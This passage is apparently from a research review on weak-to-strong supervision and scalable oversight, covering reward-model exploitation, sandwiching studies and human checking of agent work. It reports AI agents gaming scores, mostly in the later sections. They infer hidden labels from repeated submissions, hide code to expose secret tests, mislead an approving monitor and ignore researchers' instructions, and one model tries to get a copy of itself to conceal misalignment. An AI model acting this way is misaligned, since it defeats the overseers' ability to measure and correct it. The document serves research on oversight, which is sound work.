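The exploiting policy had only 8 billion parameters, yet it easily exploited a supervisor more than 40 times its size. Ordinary training would have made all three reward models look far better. The bound also depends heavily on the source of true scores. In the middle row, the same attacks succeeded 83 per cent of the time according to people and 24 per cent according to Llama 405B, which may itself have been fooled.

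The team then repaired its own 8-billion-parameter reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs in which the exploiting answer was the worse one, retrained the reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a version of the experiment with a known true score, the peak score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline started later. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. Two rounds of attack and repair tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

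*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used repaired reward models to train policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to their starting point, and the 8-billion-parameter policies won more comparisons against policies trained on the original reward model. Stronger adversarial training had no detectable advantage over a medium amount.

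### How much a trained exploit proves

The bound on L(s) concerns the supervisor, so it holds wherever the policy came from. A policy trained to fail may still behave quite unlike a model that goes wrong during ordinary training, which matters when predicting what an agent will do. In the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, repairing the exploits delayed ordinary over-optimisation, so they overlap with those that ordinary training finds. How likely an agent is to find a particular exploit is a separate question, and a developer who rejected every supervisor with a known exploit might have none left.

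The same concern applies to detectors developed on staged misbehaviour. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published agent runs with both natural and prompted misbehaviour, so researchers can check whether a detector works on both. The best monitors in its tests had a 96 per cent chance of rating a random run with reward hacking as more suspicious than a random run without it, but the agents had not been trained against the monitors.

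The objection that failing to find an exploit proves little is harder to answer. In the word game, the list of targets resisted the language model fairly well but failed completely against the search program, so a test with the language model alone would have been misleading. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks "far from complete". A capable model might even hold back during the test. Researchers can at least plant a weakness of similar difficulty and check that their attacker finds it within the same budget. If it doesn't, its failure to find other weaknesses is almost no evidence that there are none. Comparing two supervisors under the same attacks is also safer than declaring either one secure.

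A repaired supervisor may still fail against the next policy. Kirchner and colleagues trained some verifiers only on solutions from provers that maximised the verifier's score. Those verifiers became more robust to that attack, but only sometimes to attacks that used other rewards. A fair test of a repair therefore requires a kind of attack that was not used to make the repair, and a new test is needed whenever the agent becomes much more capable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit that detects a dangerous verifier before anyone trains a policy on it. Such an audit could rule out bad supervisors early, but it would not replace tests during training.

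### Exploits that take many steps

Longer tasks make exploits much harder to find by trial and error. If an exploit is a single unusual answer that a policy gives 1 per cent of the time, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including it. If it needs three unusual actions, each occurring independently in 1 per cent of attempts, it appears about once in a million attempts. At $4 per attempt, seeing it once would cost around $4 million. Finding no exploit is therefore even weaker evidence that none exists when testing a coding agent than when testing a model that answers questions.

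One way to stress-test a supervisor is to teach the policy a known exploit and then train it on the supervisor's reward. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the camera gridworld, where training with MONA replaced the exploit with the intended behaviour. The method shows whether a reward sustains an exploit, but not whether a policy would discover it. The supervisor must also have the same restricted view during the test as in normal use, because an agent that takes 40 actions can do damage where the supervisor doesn't look.

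People can also attack the supervisor themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code. Its developers attacked their automatic checks with submissions designed to earn reward without completing the task. After each successful attack, they added a new check and ran it on both the attack and the reference solutions, to make sure it caught the attack without failing good work.

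None of these studies rewarded an agent for failing a long task while satisfying a weaker supervisor. The closest, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained an agent and a monitor against each other on tasks that included web searches and WebShop. The agent earned a reward based on a partial view of its work. The monitor read the whole trajectory and either described a deception or reported none. A fixed verifier, a language model supported by automatic checks, then scored the monitor's claim. If the verifier confirmed a deception, the monitor gained c points and the agent lost a multiple of c. The monitor received 0 for correctly reporting no deception and lost c for any mistake.

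Li and colleagues prove that the best strategies for both sides are honest if the verifier's average score for any claim is off by less than c/2 and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. The limit is c/2 because the right claim beats a wrong one by at least c, and errors of c/2 in opposite directions would cancel that lead. With agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3 per cent on the search task and 39.8 per cent on WebShop over the best alternative. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

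This is encouraging evidence for weak monitors that keep learning, but it is not a worst-case test. The agent could gain from misleading the monitor, but nothing rewarded it for doing the task badly. The guarantee also depends on the verifier, and an agent trained to exploit the verifier might find errors larger than c/2.

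## Studies of people supervising models more capable than themselves

The supervisors in the stress tests were mostly programs or models, but weak-to-strong research is ultimately about supervision by people. Studies of people face the problem of how to measure supervision of work that nobody can check, which is why Burns and colleagues used small models. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks that some people can check and others cannot.

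*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a study in which the model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts, who lack some knowledge that the task requires, try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. When the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, the experts check the result. If it isn't good enough, the researchers change the method and start again. They aim to find a method that works the first time, so that people can eventually use it where no experts exist.

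### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version, in which participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many specialised subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and had a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

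| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals with the model closed 55 per cent of the gap between people alone and the experts on MMLU, and 63 per cent on QuALITY. They did this partly by asking the model for things they could check, such as a quotation from the story. On MMLU, they also asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself.

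The result is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant from each group, who scored 84 and 89 per cent without help. Excluding them is defensible because people who outperform the model aren't non-experts, but it makes the model look more helpful than it would have if they had included everyone.

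Participants were also poor at recognising when they were wrong. When the combined vote gave an answer 99 per cent confidence, the answer was correct 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. This is a serious weakness because a full sandwiching study relies on the non-experts to decide when the model is good enough.

### Model-written critiques

Participants in that experiment had to find the model's mistakes by questioning it. A model can instead write a critique for the person to read. Saunders and colleagues studied this approach in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues applied it to code in 2024. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on helping evaluators does not include such tests.

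Counting the errors found is not enough to judge a critique method, because a critique can also persuade someone to reject good work. Suppose a person working alone rejects 50 per cent of bad patches and 10 per cent of good ones, and with a critic's help rejects 70 per cent of bad patches and 30 per cent of good ones. The person catches more bad patches with help, but Youden's index, the difference between the two rejection rates, is 0.4 in both cases. A study of critiques therefore needs to include plenty of correct work and report how often people wrongly reject it.

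### Whether training makes people worse judges

The model in the 2022 experiment did not change in response to people's judgements, whereas Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged a model's output before and after RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer two-option QuALITY questions and to write short programs. For QuALITY, 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it, and could consult the story. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

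The training reward came from automated scoring rather than from these people. On QuALITY, a reward model supplied it, trained either on earlier human judgements of the same task or on general chatbot preferences. In programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
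|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

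The claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the QuALITY stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story at all. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score how good an argument sounded. The code also cut off roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task.

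Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, full stories and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. They report that the original team considers the limited information a deliberate part of a realistic design, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

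The QuALITY results are therefore better evidence about partial observation than about RLHF in general. They suggest that a policy trained on a reward computed without access to the facts may learn arguments that mislead even people who can check them. The programming result is probably less affected because its reward came from running the code, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the cuts removed.

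### People who check agents' work

A few studies from 2026 measured how well people check the work of agents that take many steps. All are small, and most participants had a technical background.

- Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, had people verify and, if necessary, correct a web agent's answers to everyday questions, such as which apartment in a city is cheapest.
- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer. The table covers the last and best controlled.
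- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a "silent" defect, which passed the available checks but broke a requirement.

| | Zhang, Hwang and Nam | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14, half from computing or engineering | 12 employees of a technology firm | 36, mostly intermediate Python programmers |
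| Time per task | 5 minutes | About 5 minutes | 6 to 11 minutes on average |
| What they saw | Answer, links and a log of steps | Answer, log of steps and screenshots | Code, agent's messages and results of basic checks |
| Faulty work caught or corrected | 61% | 54% | 39% |
| The same, with a better interface | 68% | 54% | Not tested |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a better interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to highlighted evidence in the log. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent. However, the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer correct answers. With the better interface, participants who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8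 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.6.

One likely reason is that the researchers based the highlights and checklists on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. In an earlier study by the same team, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements, but they used each format on different tasks, so the formats may not explain the difference.

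Zhang, Hwang and Nam instead gave participants working copies of the web pages the agent had relied on, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Only about a quarter of the steps in a typical log contained evidence for the answer, so this saved a lot of reading. The average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds. The rise from 61 to 68 per cent in the table is only two more corrections out of 28, which could easily be chance. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a clearer gain from a redesigned interface, with accuracy rising from 80 to 93 per cent among eight participants. But its questions were about what the agent had done, and a person can understand a log without noticing that the result is wrong.

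In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet in 79 per cent of the cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't.

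Outside the laboratory, people supervise agents before and during a task as well as at the end. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users pushed back on the agent's output in nearly half of turns. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing the agent while they configure it and plan the work. An experiment in which people give only a final verdict therefore leaves out chances to correct the agent early.

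None of the three studies in the table used people's judgements for training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used feedback from non-experts as a reward to train a model that questioned them to work out the requirements for a piece of software. Their feedback alone improved the results, and adding feedback from expert evaluators improved them further. However, the non-experts supervised the requirements, not the code written to meet them.

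### A sandwiching study for agents

A full sandwiching study could use software repairs like the invoice bug. The non-experts would be people who can read simple Python but have never maintained a large program. The researchers should first give a short test and exclude anyone who can do the repairs unaided, so that they don't have to remove participants after seeing their scores. The non-experts should also attempt some repairs without help, because calculating PGR requires a score for the weak supervisor.

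The two groups should differ in knowledge, not just in time, because hurried experts still know where to look. Twenty minutes per trajectory seems a reasonable limit to start with, since successful participants needed nearly 11 minutes to deal with a defect in a single function. Testing a few experts with the same limit and a few non-experts without one would show how much of the error comes from haste.

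The non-experts would see the whole trajectory, and the interface would record which parts they opened. They could practise on other repairs with known outcomes but would receive no answers for the main tasks. Half could also receive a model-written critique. Before the experts check anything, each participant should estimate what share of the agent's patches work, to test whether the group can tell when its supervision has succeeded.

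The researchers should then train the agent on the non-experts' verdicts, because a supervisor who judges an untrained agent accurately may not stay accurate once it is trained. Reinforcement learning directly from the non-experts would need too many judgements, so the researchers would fit a reward model to the verdicts and use it to train the agent. Another copy of the agent, trained using a thorough set of tests, would provide the performance ceiling. The non-experts would then judge new attempts by the original agent and the agent trained on their verdicts, mixed together and unlabelled. If they passed a larger share of the trained agent's failed attempts than of the original's, that would mean training had made the agent's failures more convincing.

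To establish the truth, the researchers would run a separate set of hidden tests, and two experts would inspect each attempt with full access to the machine and no time limit. The experts should not know which agent made the attempt or what the non-experts decided.

Such a study is laborious but feasible. If the non-experts pass 45 per cent of failed attempts before training and 60 per cent after, an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change requires about 170 failed attempts from each agent, assuming the judgements are independent. Adding the same number of successful attempts, to measure false alarms, brings the total to 680 judgements, or about 227 hours at 20 minutes each. The judgements used for training and the experts' time would add to this.

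### Whether weak models are fair stand-ins for people

A small model could make those 680 judgements far faster, so researchers will probably keep using models for most experiments. There is some direct evidence that people and weak models behave differently, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, mentioned in the discussion of partial observation, states one difference. No published study seems to have compared them as supervisors of the same long agent trajectories.

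Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) used an overview to find a relevant part of a coding agent's log, then inspected only that part. A model can take in the entire log but may still fail to use the evidence in it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72 per cent of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and that in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. People and models can therefore miss the same fault for different reasons, and a shorter log might help a person much more than a model.

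A person's judgement also depends on what happened just before. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task differences. A frozen model that judges each attempt separately cannot become complacent after a run of good work, but it also cannot learn from experience. The participants, by contrast, fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results.

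People may also change their minds about what they want. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was good enough. An experiment with a fixed answer key would count that as a supervision error, even though the participant got what they wanted.

It isn't clear whether an agent could more easily exploit human supervisors or model supervisors. Burns and colleagues feared that future models would predict human errors especially well. But people make partly different mistakes from one another, while several copies of one model would mostly repeat the same error. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, combining four people's answers raised accuracy by 9 points on QuALITY, though by less than 3 on MMLU.

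Researchers can test whether a small model is a good stand-in for human supervisors by having it and people judge the same failed attempts. They should compare which failures each passes, as well as how many. If a person and the model each pass 45 per cent of the failures but make unrelated mistakes, only about 20 per cent of the failures will be passed by both. Some overlap is inevitable because certain failures are hard for everyone to spot, so the best baseline is the overlap between two people. If the model agrees with a person about as often as another person does, it is a reasonable substitute at that stage of training. Researchers should repeat the comparison on the trained agent's attempts, since an agent may learn to exploit the model in ways that would not fool a person.

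## Score exploitation that researchers did not plan for

Stress tests don't show whether an agent would look for exploits when its developers had asked only for good results. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments and evaluations run for other purposes, in which researchers found that agents had exploited the scoring. In one case, the agents were working on weak-to-strong supervision.

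### Agents that researched weak-to-strong training

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to invent better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

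Each agent worked in an isolated workspace that contained no correct labels, but shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. To test an idea, an agent trained a student and sent its answers to the test questions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked.

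The problem the agents were solving has the same form as the 2023 experiments, with one weak label per question and a student that takes no actions, so the figure of 0.97 is not evidence that weak supervision works on long tasks. But the research itself was a long task. The agents planned, wrote code and ran experiments for days, and a single number determined whether an attempt counted as progress. Nobody trained them on that number, but they could see it and try again, which created a pressure to exploit it similar to the pressure from training.

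Several of their methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, used the student's preferences to estimate which weak labels were probably wrong and corrected them before training. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, adjusted the student until it gave the same confident verdict regardless of the order of the two replies, which requires no labels.

The researchers then applied the two best methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was about twice that of the best hand-tuned method. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

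In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the method gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the team measured them crudely. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The method with a PGR of 0.97 has apparently not been tested on the production system.

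### Four shortcuts and what they mean for PGR

The agents also raised PGR through shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. When the team patched the set-up, the agents found new shortcuts. The last two columns of the table are inferences about which checks would expose each one.

| Shortcut | What the agents did | Would new questions from similar sources reveal it? | Would a different kind of task reveal it? |
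|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data | Chose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, or guessed which model had written a program | Often not, because the pattern may recur | Probably |
| Lucky seeds | Trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next | Yes | Yes |
| Labels inferred from scores | Changed one answer at a time and checked whether PGR rose | Yes | Yes |
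| Running the code | Wrote tests for the programs and read off which ones worked | No | Yes, unless a program can check those answers too |

The third shortcut needs only one extra submission per label. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions and the ceiling is 20 percentage points above the weak teacher. Changing one answer moves the student's accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change reveals the label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which would add at most 0.025 to PGR in this example. With unlimited submissions, they could have continued through the whole test. The researchers found that only a very strict limit, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours, stopped these hacks. With more generous limits, the agents budgeted their submissions.

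Wen, Qiu and colleagues checked for shortcuts in the usual way, by including harder questions from outside the training distribution, such as competition mathematics. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on those too, so the researchers ask for tests on entirely new datasets. They also acknowledge that repeated scoring turned the test set into a validation set. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the 0.97 score should not come from a known shortcut. But it is the best of many scores on the same test questions, so it is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the best method works.

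The server calculated PGR from correct labels, so the score had none of the errors that a weak judge makes. The agents could still exploit it, because it measures only how good the student's answers are, and the researchers also cared how the student arrived at them. An agent that runs the programs can get a PGR near 1 without using the weak teacher. An easy control would be to shuffle the weak labels and rerun the winning method. If PGR hardly fell, the teacher had contributed little. This would also show how much the legitimate methods depend on the teacher and how much on the student's existing knowledge.

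Mistaking a shortcut for a solution could be dangerous if developers relied on the method to supervise a more capable model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince developers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) made the score harder to exploit. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train deception, sycophancy and eight other faults out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions. Before each training run, it had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitor checked whether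 the code used forbidden data or differed from the description.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each measured how much of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling the method closed. The baseline was the untrained model, as in the earlier discussion of PGR, but the ceiling was a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. A method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero overall.

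Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in a further test they reduced the faults in nearly all of the simulated conversations. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports the earlier advice to use several datasets.

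The method also had to preserve general ability, but this check was loose. A method failed only if the trained model's confidence interval on one of three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's, so a drop of 10 points could pass. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

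After the runs, a monitor read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some attempts did more than one). Only a lucky rerun reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and 2.4 per cent is best read as a minimum.

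In one part of the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is a promising case of a weaker model improving a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit that produced the score. The experiment therefore tests whether a weaker model can design training, not whether its own judgements can replace a reliable score.

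### When the agents stop doing the research

Independent runs produced similar behaviour. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about work at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes teams of four to six Claude agents whose results appeared on a shared leaderboard. In one run, which the researcher in charge had thought went well, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. One agent dismissed the practice score as uninformative and optimised the supposedly held-out score instead. Another decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row.

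In another run, the agents had to improve a blog post that a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to get a lucky grade. The researchers told them during the run to do proper research, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that the behaviour would survive later training. The score was faulty because the first attempts already got nearly full marks. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods, and they did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. The post suggests that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score left to raise. That is plausible, but the three runs also had different tasks, so comparing them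 can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Three estimates for one model

Cheating can also make an agent's capability impossible to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

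| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours. METR searches the records for cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand, and then has several people review what it finds. Any cheating METR missed would make even the lowest estimate too high.

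A PGR figure for agents would have the same problem. Suppose a student makes ten attempts, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30, 50 or 70 per cent, depending on whether cheating counts as failure, is left out or counts as success. If the weak supervisor scores 20 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, PGR is 0.17, 0.50 or 0.83 respectively. Counting cheating as failure is best for judging whether supervision produced the intended work, but a study should report all three figures and check the ceiling model for cheating just as carefully.

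Later tests may not remove the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. For now, people probably still have to design the scores that automated researchers will try to raise.

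### How common it is, and why it happens

Developers' public reports reveal little about how often reward hacking occurs in production training. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR adds that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.) Neither account gives the rate at which such behaviour earned a reward during training, which would be the most useful figure for planning a study of weak supervision.

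Tests of released models do measure how often they exploit scoring, but the rates depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating and Grok 78 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, the same Claude model exploited the scoring 4.1 per cent of the time, while rates for other models ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. A rate from either test would poorly predict how often a model exploits scoring in a new environment with different loopholes.

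The cause is also uncertain. METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025) attributed the reward hacking in its tests to misalignment, because the models were aware that they were cheating. That awareness rules out a simple misunderstanding of the task, but the tendency could still have come from reinforcement learning, other training or the instructions. METR's later report says that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. The Arcadia agents were explicitly told to maximise a score, so some of their behaviour may have been obedience to a badly chosen instruction.

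Separating these causes requires a controlled experiment. Researchers could give the same agent the same task while varying whether it can see a score and whether it is told to maximise the score or to solve the problem. Repeating the experiment with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training increased cheating, provided that the earlier checkpoint could already find the loopholes.
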